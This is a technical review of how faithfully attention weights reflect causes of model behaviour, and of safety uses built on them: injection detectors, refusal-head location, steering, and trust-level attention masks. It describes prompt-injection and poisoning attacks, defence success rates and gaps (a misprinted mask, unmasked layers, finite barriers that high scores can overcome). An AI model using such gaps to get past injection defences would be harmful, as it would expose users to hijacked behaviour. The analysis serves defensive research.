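# How faithful attention-based measurements are as grounds for AI safety interventions

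## How attention works and what safety work uses it for

Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost every current large language model, moves information between positions in a text. For each pair of positions, it computes an attention weight, which is the share of the information gathered at one position that comes from the other. Anyone with access to a model's internals can read these weights, and a plot of them seems to show which parts of the text influenced the model's output. AI safety researchers use the weights to detect attacks, to find the components that produce refusals, and to keep a model following its instructions.

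Attention weights may not show what causes a model's behaviour. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces a dispute about this back to 2019, when several groups showed that they could change attention patterns drastically without changing a model's predictions. How far anyone should trust a safety measure built on attention depends on when attention weights, and experiments that alter them, track the causes of behaviour, which is still an open question.

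### One attention head, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. Attention heads are parallel units that copy information between positions. Each head first multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices learned during training, which produces three shorter vectors called the query, key and value. The query comes from the position that receives information. The key and value come from a position that might supply it, and the value is the content that position would supply.

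For each pair of positions the head computes a score: it multiplies query and key entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that every weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights of one receiving position sum to 1. Finally the head multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through an output matrix that restores the original vector length. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for examining and altering the insides of language models, write the whole procedure in two formulas, given here without the layer and head indices:

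$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right) \qquad\qquad \text{head output} = A\,(xW_V)\,W_O$$

Here x holds the incoming vectors, the four W matrices produce the queries, keys, values and output, d is the length of a query, and A is the table of attention weights. M is the mask, which is zero for each permitted connection and minus infinity for each forbidden one. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, a forbidden connection gets a weight of exactly zero. Language models use the mask to stop each position from receiving information from later ones.

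In this example with invented numbers, one attention head processes the last token of "Never share passwords". The head's query at "passwords" is (2, 0, 0, 2).

| Token | Key | Query × key | Score (÷ √4) | e^score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| share | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| passwords | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 0, 2, 0) |

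The weighted sum of the values is (1.33, 0.18, 0.49, 0). Because the three values have the same length in this example, about two thirds of what the head copies to "passwords" comes from "Never". If an experimenter masks "Never", the other two weights rise to 0.27 and 0.73 because the weights must still sum to 1, even though nothing about those two tokens has changed. Lowering the score of "Never" without masking it also raises the other two weights. For example, subtracting 2.3 from the score divides its e^score by ten and reduces the weight of "Never" to 0.17.

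Zhang and colleagues describe an attention head as two units. The query and key matrices determine where a position attends, and the value and output matrices determine what the head transmits. An attention weight measures only where a position attends, not what the head transmits.

### From one head to a whole model

The vector that a head starts from and adds to is the residual stream, a running total at each position to which every layer contributes. A layer first adds the summed output of its attention heads. It then adds the output of a feed-forward block, a small network that transforms the vector further:

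$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x) \qquad\qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{feed-forward}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so in a standard transformer information moves between positions only through attention. Some defences rely on this. An attention weight in a late layer applies to a position, not to the word that was originally there, because earlier heads have already copied information from other positions into that one.

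Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 5,120 attention heads (80 layers of 64), and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has 1,536 (24 layers of 64), according to *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026). For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the Llama model computes roughly two and a half billion attention weights. Any measurement therefore involves choosing some heads and positions and ignoring or averaging the rest. That choice can go wrong, for instance because many heads put much of their weight on an attention sink, a position (often the first) that receives weight whatever its meaning. Some newer architectures cannot be measured this way at all, because models with linear attention have no explicit weight for each pair of tokens (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

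### Four uses in safety work

A refusal is when a model declines a request, usually a harmful one. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in outside text, such as a web page or an email, to try to divert a model from its user's task. Usage varies. *BASIS* (2026) calls these injections "indirect" and also counts instructions that an attacker types in as the user. Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, classes jailbreaks as this second, "direct" kind.

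Detection requires the least work from the model's operator, who only has to read the attention weights and compute a score. Attention Tracker, the best-known example, flags a prompt when attention shifts from the user's task towards injected text, according to *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). *BASIS* trains small classifiers on how each head divides its attention between instructions and data. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, use attention to find individual injected tokens and remove them, so that the model can continue with the rest. Attention can also help predict ordinary errors, such as an agent calling the wrong tool.

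*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) separates three events that a detector might detect: an injection is present, the model recognises it, and the model follows it. The paper cites work by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, encountered an injection and a classifier on its internal states detected it. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

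Safety researchers also use attention to locate the heads behind a behaviour such as refusal, so that they can monitor, protect or edit those heads. The usual experiment is head ablation, in which researchers remove a head's output, or replace it with an average, and measure what changes. Steering alters attention scores while the model runs, so that chosen text gets more or less weight. PASTA reweights attention to text that a user has marked. InstABoost adds a constant to the scores of an instruction, and SpotLight does so only when the instruction's share of attention has fallen too low.

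The remaining use is isolation, which cuts or narrows the connections through which untrusted text could influence the rest. Gupta's *Can AI Keep a Secret?* proposes the most radical version, which gives every token a trust level and separates the levels with an attention mask of minus infinity. Gupta argues that because attention is the only channel between positions, text behind a complete mask cannot influence what lies in front of it in any layer. That reasoning is sound if the mask also blocks every indirect path through intermediate positions. However, the theorem requires that trusted positions never draw on untrusted ones, and the mask as printed instead stops untrusted positions from drawing on trusted ones. The scheme also gives each generated token the lowest trust level in its history, so a guarantee for trusted positions would not cover an answer written after an untrusted web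 page enters the context. Gupta reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded, but this is an experimental result that the proof does not support.

Complete masks have a more general problem, because a model can't summarise a web page without drawing on it. Other designs block only some of the attention. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) study systems that retrieve documents to answer a question. They mask the documents from one another but let the question and the answer attend to all of them. Shilov and colleagues train a separate gate for each head to scale its attention to untrusted text, much as in the "Never" example above. This takes only 46,080 trained parameters for the Llama model.

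### Faithfulness, necessity and sufficiency

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, defined the terms used to judge such measurements. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output. To show the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. They also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

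Explanations that look plausible to people do not seem to be more faithful in practice. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the words that attribution methods, including attention, picked out with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons. Across three language models, agreement with the annotators had no detectable relation to the paper's faithfulness score, with correlations below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, the comparison could have missed a weak relation, but probably not a strong one. On this evidence, an attention plot that highlights sensible words does not indicate that the model used them.

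Faithfulness comes in degrees, and nobody can observe it directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have only proxies, each with its own assumptions. Most proxies involve either removing something, which tests whether it is necessary, or keeping only that thing, which tests whether it is sufficient. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it reliably damages the behaviour, the definition *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) uses for attention heads. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the rest. Kadem and Zheng describe a case where the difference matters. When two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both changes a lot. Neither head is necessary by itself, so a researcher who ablates heads one at a time will miss the pair.

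Basu and Chakraborty work through a test of whether the words that attention highlights are sufficient for a model's prediction. The model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty text. Attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. That is more than 46 of 50 (92%) random selections of the same size preserve. Replacing the other words with words from unrelated examples, instead of deleting them, lowers the preserved share to 39%, and the two words then beat only 68% of random selections. The explanation is the same in both tests, so its apparent faithfulness depends on how the other words are removed.

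### Three claims about attention

Work on attention and safety tends to conflate three claims. The first is that attention weights predict some outcome, such as whether an attack succeeds. The second is that information copied along the attended connection produces the effect. The third is that changing the attention changes the behaviour as intended.

*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) gives evidence that a model can attend most to the right option and still choose a wrong one. It studies agents that must choose one tool from a list. Its main measure is attention to the correct tool's entry in the list (including its name) minus average attention to the other entries. Across four models, this margin separated right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.751 (the chance that a random right choice scores above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing) when measured on the tokens of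 the answer itself. At the last token before the answer, when a warning would be useful, the AUROC was only 0.603. The margin therefore predicts correct choices, but rather weakly. In 198 failures on a public benchmark, where the model called the wrong tool, the correct tool still had the most attention of all candidates 80% of the time, compared with 21% expected by chance.

Attention works much better as a means of control. Adding 8 to the attention scores of the correct tool's whole entry repaired 91% of the failures and spoiled under 3% of the choices that had been right, though this requires already knowing the correct tool. Part of the effect comes from the model copying the boosted name. When Chen left the name out of the boost, it repaired only 44% of the failures and spoiled 39% of the right choices. Chen is too quick to conclude that the old objection to attention as explanation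 "does not apply" because the experiment manipulates attention. Adding 8 multiplies a token's share before normalisation by nearly 3,000, and a vector added to the residual stream, which does not edit the attention scores directly, repaired largely the same failures. Both interventions are effective at changing the choice of tool, but their success does not show which route carried the original mistake.

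Two other papers suggest that what predicts a model's behaviour often isn't what causes it, although they study information that can be read from a model's internal states more than attention weights. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) ranks the attention heads of seven models by how well they encode the time horizon of a text and by how much the model's behaviour depends on them, and finds the two kinds of ranking almost unrelated. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds that many of the features a classifier can use to predict a behaviour have little effect on it.

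Controlling attention can also fail, even when the attention moves in the desired direction. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of injections against automatic grading systems, found that defensive instructions that drew more attention did not necessarily suppress the attack better. However, the study averaged attention over all layers and heads, which could hide a few that matter. An intervention may also achieve one goal while undermining another. Shilov and colleagues' gates cut a trained attacker's success rate against GPT-OSS-20B from 97% without a defence to 10%. In a separate test on emails, the same gates also cut the rate at which the model flagged injections for the user from 11% to 3%.

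A detector only has to predict, but it must predict the right event among the three that Gupta and Tembey distinguish, and it must do so for the attacks that will actually arrive, including those by people who know how the detector works. Locating heads requires identifying the causal route, which takes evidence that the heads are necessary and preferably that they are sufficient. Steering requires control. Chen's repairs show that steering can work without any account of the route, but without one we can't know when it will stop working.

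Isolation by a complete mask needs none of the three, because it depends on the architecture, not the weights. If a design leaves some connections open, isolation again depends on the route, because the mask stops only harm that travels through the connections it closes. Dekel and colleagues planted one misleading document among five, and their mask lowered the attacker's success rate on three sets of questions, from 0.68 to 0.41, from 0.47 to 0.20 and from 0.41 to 0.17. Part of the harm evidently passed between documents. The rest presumably reached the answer directly, through connections that a question-answering system needs.

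## What the mathematics says about weight and influence

A complete mask can guarantee that one piece of text has no influence on another. An attention weight tells us far less, because of the way a head builds its output at a position i:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j$$

Here α is the weight that position i gives to position j, and ṽ is the value vector at position j after the output matrix has transformed it. The weight is only one factor in each term. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a value vector of length 1 adds one of length 0.2. The second position has a quarter of the weight but adds two and a half times as much. Direction also matters, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them up.

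An attention weight of exactly zero rules out a direct contribution through that head, but a small positive weight alone doesn't rule out a large one, because the size of the contribution also depends on the length of the value vector.

### Contribution weights

The obvious repair is to measure the whole term instead of the weight alone. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, do this by asking how much of the output each term supplies along the output's own direction:

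$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij} \times \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \times \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The angle brackets stand for the sum of entry-by-entry products and the double bars for length. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Contribution weights sum to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative, which means that a token's contribution points against the output. The two researchers used the summed output of all heads in a layer as the reference in their experiments, so the score also reflects how much each head adds.

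Attention weights are a poor guide to contributions. In Llama-3.1-8B, they explained 5.5% of the variance in contribution weights across all tokens, and 44.9% when the first token (usually a sink) was excluded. For the remaining tokens, multiplying the weight by the relative length of the value vector raised the figure to 57.9%, while multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83.4%. Direction therefore matters more than length, which weakens the case for simpler corrections that only multiply weights by lengths.

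Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested whether their scores identify the tokens that matter most to a model's predictions. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest or lowest ranked to zero in every layer, and recorded the change in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Across four models and two collections of text, contribution weights gave the best ranking at every removal rate and raw attention weights the worst. However, the test favors rankings that take account of the value vector's length. Setting a value vector to zero leaves every attention weight in that layer unchanged, so removing a token with a short value vector changes the layer's output little. The main comparison left the sinks in place, because deleting them would have made the attention-based rankings look disproportionately bad.

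A contribution weight of zero does not mean that a token is irrelevant, as this invented head shows.

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | (−1, 0) | (−0.4, 0) | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | 1 |

The output is (0, 0.2), and by this measure all of it comes from C. But A and B score zero only because they cancel each other. Setting A's value vector to zero changes the output to (−0.4, 0.2), which is more than twice as long and points mostly in another direction. Contribution weights also describe only the output of one attention layer. They don't show whether later layers use, cancel or ignore what a token added, or where the content of its value vector came from.

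### Attention sinks

Weight and contribution differ most at attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how sinks arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add extreme values to the vectors of a few tokens. Normalisation, which rescales each vector before the next block, then makes those vectors nearly constant regardless of the text, so heads can use them as a fixed place to put attention. Sun and colleagues could suppress either the extreme values or the sinks by changing the architecture or training, without making the models worse at predicting text. Sinks therefore seem to be a by-product of common design choices.

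The best evidence on whether sinks contribute anything comes from models that process images as well as text. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models on questions about a small object in a large photograph. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention within the image were spread evenly. For the seven models with substantial sinks, the table gives the sinks' share of the attention within the image, the length of their contribution relative to the head's whole output, and the cosine between the output with and without that contribution.

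| Model | Share of attention within the image | Contribution relative to output | Cosine with and without sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.02 |

In the first four models, every layer can attend to the whole prompt. Their image sinks received 0.29 to 0.77 of the attention within the image but contributed only 0.03 to 0.16 of the output's length. These ranges somewhat exaggerate the gap, because the attention figure covers only the image while the output also includes what the head copied from text. A sink in the text received roughly half to three quarters of the question's attention in these models, so the image sinks' share of all attention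 must have been considerably smaller. The lengths of the value vectors are better evidence. The sinks' value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the median for image tokens.

An intervention on the keys supports the same conclusion. A sink's key points in the same direction as the text sink's key. When the researchers gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens took 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. When they instead shifted the sinks' keys along this direction to a typical value, the attention went back to the text sink, and accuracy in the four models changed by at most three percentage points. Before the shift, the most-attended image token never lay on the object in question. Afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of images, although the object had gained no attention. The original attention map would therefore have misled a reader about where the model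 got its answer.

The three Gemma 4 models show the same pattern of attention, but their heavily attended tokens also contribute the most. Most of their layers attend only within a sliding window, a limited stretch of preceding tokens, so the question's tokens can't attend to the text sink. A few image tokens take its place, but these have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate what the layer's attention adds. A contribution above 1 in the table means that the other tokens partly cancelled it. It is less clear how far Gemma's answers depend on these sinks, because the key edit hardly reduced the attention they received. Still, we can't discard sinks from an attention map without checking the model's value vectors.

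A sink with a small value vector can still affect the model's output. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in Llama-3.1-8B towards zero, perplexity rose steadily. That vector points slightly against the value vectors of the other tokens (with a cosine of about −0.2), so it offsets the sum of many small, uninformative contributions. This is compatible with the vision-language results, because the attention that had gone to the edited image sinks moved to a text sink that was still in place, and that sink's contribution was 0.38 to 0.66 times the length of the output vector.

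A sink can also affect a head's output through the softmax, even if its value vector is near zero. If the sink holds 0.9 of the weight, all other tokens share the remaining 0.1, and the head adds little to the residual stream. Masking the sink would multiply every other weight by ten. Contribution weights don't measure this effect because they are calculated from the attention weights after the softmax.

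Because of attention sinks, a large shift in attention from instructions to data may carry hardly any content. The shift is therefore weaker evidence that the model has begun to follow the data. A detector such as BASIS could still be useful, because it only requires a reliable correlation, and attention to sinks may even help to detect hallucinations.

### What a weight refers to in a deep layer

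Even a perfect measure of how much each position contributes within a layer would not show which words an attention weight in a later layer refers to, because earlier heads have already mixed information between positions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that this mixing is heavy, although most positions can still be identified with the word that started there.

The same paper proves that a head's output does not determine its weights. Suppose three tokens have one-number value vectors 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both produce an output of 2, although the middle token looks dominant in the first set and minor in the second. Once a text has more tokens than the value vectors have entries, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that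 this proof ignores where weights come from. A real model computes them from queries and keys through a softmax, and how far that narrows the alternatives depends strongly on how many entries the key vectors have. This is a fair objection to any claim that a trained model could easily swap one set of weights for another, but it doesn't show that a large weight implies a large effect.

Two well-known methods try to trace deep attention back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat the model as a network of pipes whose sizes are the attention weights, averaged over heads. To represent the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward, they mix each layer's table of weights A equally with the identity matrix I, in which every position attends only to itself:

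$$\bar A = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies the tables of attention weights across layers. Attention flow treats the weights as capacities in a network and computes the maximum flow from an input token to the output.

A two-layer example shows the difference. A model's input has an injected instruction (treated as one token), then a full stop, then the position where the answer begins. In layer 1 the full stop gives 0.9 of its attention to the instruction and 0.1 to itself, while the answer position attends only to itself. In layer 2 the answer position gives 0.8 to the full stop and 0.2 to itself. Layer 2 shows no attention to the instruction, although the instruction may have reached the answer through the full stop. After the halving, the weight from the instruction to the full stop is 0.45 and the weight from the full stop to the answer is 0.4. Rollout multiplies these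 weights and gives the instruction a score of 0.18, compared with 0.22 for the full stop's own content and 0.60 for the answer position. Flow takes the smallest weight along each route, so the instruction and the full stop each score 0.4.

Rollout and flow can both track a token's importance much better than raw weights do. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, and measured each input token's importance by replacing it with a marker for an unknown word. In the final layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the middle layers, raw weights had almost no correlation with it. Rollout and flow had little advantage on a sentiment classifier, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each token. The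 final-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Both methods are only approximations, as Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge. They ignore the feed-forward blocks, the length and direction of the value vectors, and the differences between heads. The equal split between attention and the residual stream is also a convention. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used gradients to trace the most influential path from each word to the output of BERT, an older language model. On these paths, 75.4% of the steps went through the direct copy rather than an attention head. This is a proportion of steps rather than of influence, but it gives little support for assuming a fixed equal split.

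In current language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so early tokens have more routes to the output and collect more rollout and flow for that reason alone. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, correct for this by normalising for position. They also weaken a theoretical argument for attention flow, that it yields Shapley values, a standard way in game theory to divide a total fairly among contributors. An earlier proof assumed that tokens in the same layer don't compete, but two tokens can both feed a third whose outgoing connection has capacity for the flow from only one of them, so what the second adds depends on whether the first is already there. Metzger and colleagues get Shapley values by computing each token's flow separately and defining the total as the sum, which they call trivial. In any case,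 these values divide up attention flow, not the model's answer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) is rightly careful to use "influence" only for what the rollout calculation encodes, not for the exact evolution of the model's internal states.

### When a mask guarantees non-influence

It is hard to measure how much information passes between two positions, but in a pure transformer we can determine exactly whether any can pass. Attention is the only channel between positions in such a model, so a mask that blocks every attention route between two positions prevents any information from passing between them.

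Gupta's theorem requires a mask that lets each position draw only on positions of equal or higher trust. Under this mask, the text at an untrusted position p does not affect the state at any position q with higher trust. Gupta proves this by induction, showing that the claim holds before the first layer and that each layer preserves it.

Before the first layer, the state at q depends only on its own token, so the claim holds. Now suppose that it holds after some layer for every position more trusted than p. In the next layer, q can attend only to positions at least as trusted as itself, all of which are therefore also more trusted than p. Their states do not depend on p, by assumption, and neither do the keys and values that the head computes from them. Because the mask acts before the softmax, p does not enter the total by which the head divides its weights either. The remaining operations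 use only the state at q itself. The new state at q is therefore independent of p, and the same step applies to each following layer up to the last. Gupta writes the conclusion as a derivative:

$$\frac{\partial H_q^{(N)}}{\partial e_p} = 0$$

Here H is the state at q after all N layers and e is the input vector at p. The proof depends on the ordering of trust levels. If q could attend to a position r that could attend to p, information would travel from p to r in one layer and from r to q in the next, even if the direct connection between p and q were masked.

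The guarantee holds only if all its conditions are met. One is that the mask covers every head in every layer. Gupta reports replacing the "20 decoder layers" of Llama-3-8B, but that model has 32 (Sun and colleagues count 64 blocks, two per layer). If the figure of 20 is correct, twelve layers ran without the mask. A single unmasked layer is enough to let untrusted content into a trusted position, from which masked layers can copy it onwards. Blocking attention in only some layers or heads can be a useful experiment, but it doesn't isolate untrusted content.

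The trust labels must also be correct and stay attached when the model stores keys and values for reuse. In Gupta's tests, 7.1% of attacks succeeded without cryptographic signatures on the labels, and 9.4% succeeded when the stored keys and values carried no trust levels. Given the doubts about the printed mask, these figures are weak evidence about the theorem, but they show how much the defense depends on these two safeguards.

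The proof assumes that only attention connects the positions. For instance, it holds the layout of the text fixed. If untrusted text sits between two trusted passages, its length changes the distance between them, and most models use distance to compute attention scores. The mask hides the untrusted text's content but not its length, unless the designer also fixes the position numbers. Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, limit how many tokens each network accepts, so tokens compete for places, which creates another channel between positions. The theorem also does not cover an answer that draws on untrusted text.

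This last condition makes softer barriers attractive. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give each token one of four trust labels and add a learned number to the attention score for each pair of labels. The number starts out strongly negative where the user's text or the model's own output attends to untrusted text. A finite number cannot provide the architectural guarantee they claim. Suppose that 100 trusted tokens each have a score of 0 and that the barrier subtracts 12 from every untrusted score. An untrusted token with an original score of 0 then receives a weight of about 0.00000006, but one with an original score of 16.6 receives half of all the attention. The architecture does not prevent such a high score, though whether an attacker can find text that reaches it depends on the model. Zhang, Huang and Gu correctly argue that attackers cannot change a token's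 label by optimising its wording, but attackers only need to change its score.

Tiny attention weights don't guarantee a small final effect either, since later blocks can amplify what gets through. Sun and colleagues found feed-forward blocks in Llama 2 7B that greatly magnify any input lying along one particular direction, which produces the extreme values behind attention sinks. This shows that a small input to a layer need not stay small, but not that an attacker could exploit such a block.

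The learned barrier was a very effective defence. On Llama-3-8B, two kinds of attack optimised with full access to the model succeeded 1.44% and 1.56% of the time, compared with 50.71% and 48.44% without a defence. Switching off the barrier in the trained model raised the success rate of ordinary attacks on three unfamiliar sets of tasks from at most 0.03% to between 68% and 90%, so the barrier was what had been stopping them. However, in the training examples only the injected sentence was labelled untrusted, while the document around it counted as permitted text. A real application would rarely know which parts of a document to label untrusted. Gupta's own soft version of the mask let through 1.2% of attacks, while the hard version let through none. Rates this low may well be acceptable for some uses, but they were measured against particular attacks, and no theorem rules out higher rates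 under a stronger attack.

Hybrid models lose the guarantee for a different reason. They combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text and pass it from each position to the next. Gupta's proof requires attention to be the "sole inter-position channel", so it does not hold for these models. An untrusted token can change the summary, and the change reaches every later position however strict the attention mask is. To restore the proof, a designer would have to rebuild the recurrent layers to keep a separate summary for each trust level, updated only by tokens of that level or higher.

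## Comparing attention weights with other measures of importance

A large attention weight need not mean a large effect, but we can't tell from the mathematics alone how often weight and effect differ in trained models. To find out, several groups in 2019 compared attention weights with other measures of importance. Their debate is now mostly of historical interest because it concerned text classifiers, many of them recurrent networks, which pass a running summary of the text from word to word. These classifiers usually processed each text in both directions, so the hidden state (the summary at a given word) could contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then gave each hidden state a weight and added up the weighted states, and a final layer turned the sum into a prediction.

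### Gradients, deleted words and shuffled weights

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both expectations in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained models on seven binary classification tasks, using texts such as film reviews and hospital discharge summaries, and on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

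They also ranked the words of each text by gradient (the output's sensitivity to the word, computed with the attention weights held fixed) and by leave-one-out score (the change in output after deleting the word). They compared these rankings with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. At a τ of 0.4, two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. The table gives the average τ for some of the tasks, with a range where it differed between predicted classes.

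| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, averaging network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
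| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

In the recurrent networks, attention agreed only weakly with either measure, while gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Attention did much better in the averaging network, which processes each word separately before the attention layer. Part of that contrast follows from the formula for the gradient. If the output is y = σ(θ · Σ α h), where h are the hidden states, α their weights, θ the final layer's parameters and σ the function that turns a score into a probability, then the gradient for word t is

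$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \sigma' \sum_s \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

In the averaging network, word t affects only its own hidden state, so its gradient has a single term, proportional to the word's attention weight. This guarantees some agreement between gradients and attention weights. In a recurrent network, word t can affect every hidden state, so its gradient combines all the weights. The low correlations mainly show that a weight on a hidden state isn't a weight on the word at that position, which is also the problem with deep layers in a transformer.

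Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would change a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the model put most weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. The probability was still 0.01 with weights that were highest on "was" instead, and shuffling changed it by a median of only 0.006. Many other texts gave similar results, but shuffling did change the prediction when the model had classified a patient as diabetic, probably because a few words are enough to identify diabetes.

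Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why the weights often mattered so little. Before the final σ, the model's score is a weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would receive on their own:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i$$

Attention weights have little effect on a prediction when every hidden state supports it about equally. Suppose a classifier uses the weights to average the scores of three hidden states. If the scores are 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2, any set of weights gives a probability between 0.978 and 0.985. If they are 4, 0 and 0, moving all the weight from the first word to the second lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.50. Recurrent networks tend towards the first case because they spread the evidence over the whole text. In one news classifier, a single hidden state gave the correct class a probability of 0.89 on average. Tutek and Šnajder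 retrained the model with a penalty that kept each hidden state close to its word's input vector, and the figure fell to 0.62. Shuffling the weights then lowered F1 (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) by 14.6 points instead of 3.9, while F1 without shuffling fell by only about one point. The penalty gave the weights more control over the prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that the largest weight marks the most important word.

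### Erasing what attention ranks highest

An easier test for attention compares only the hidden states that the attention layer receives, not the original words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran this test on models that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers. Their main design combined words into sentences and sentences into a document, and its final attention layer usually weighted ten sentences or fewer. They set chosen weights in that layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

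Erasing the most-attended sentence usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, and in most exceptions the two sentences had received nearly equal attention. However, erasing the most-attended sentence changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. This low rate is weak evidence against attention as a measure of importance, because a document can repeat the same information. For example, a question about sports may mention sport in three sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

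Serrano and Smith erased items one after another, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradients, computed for each attention weight, often needed fewer still. In all 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many documents as it lost. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

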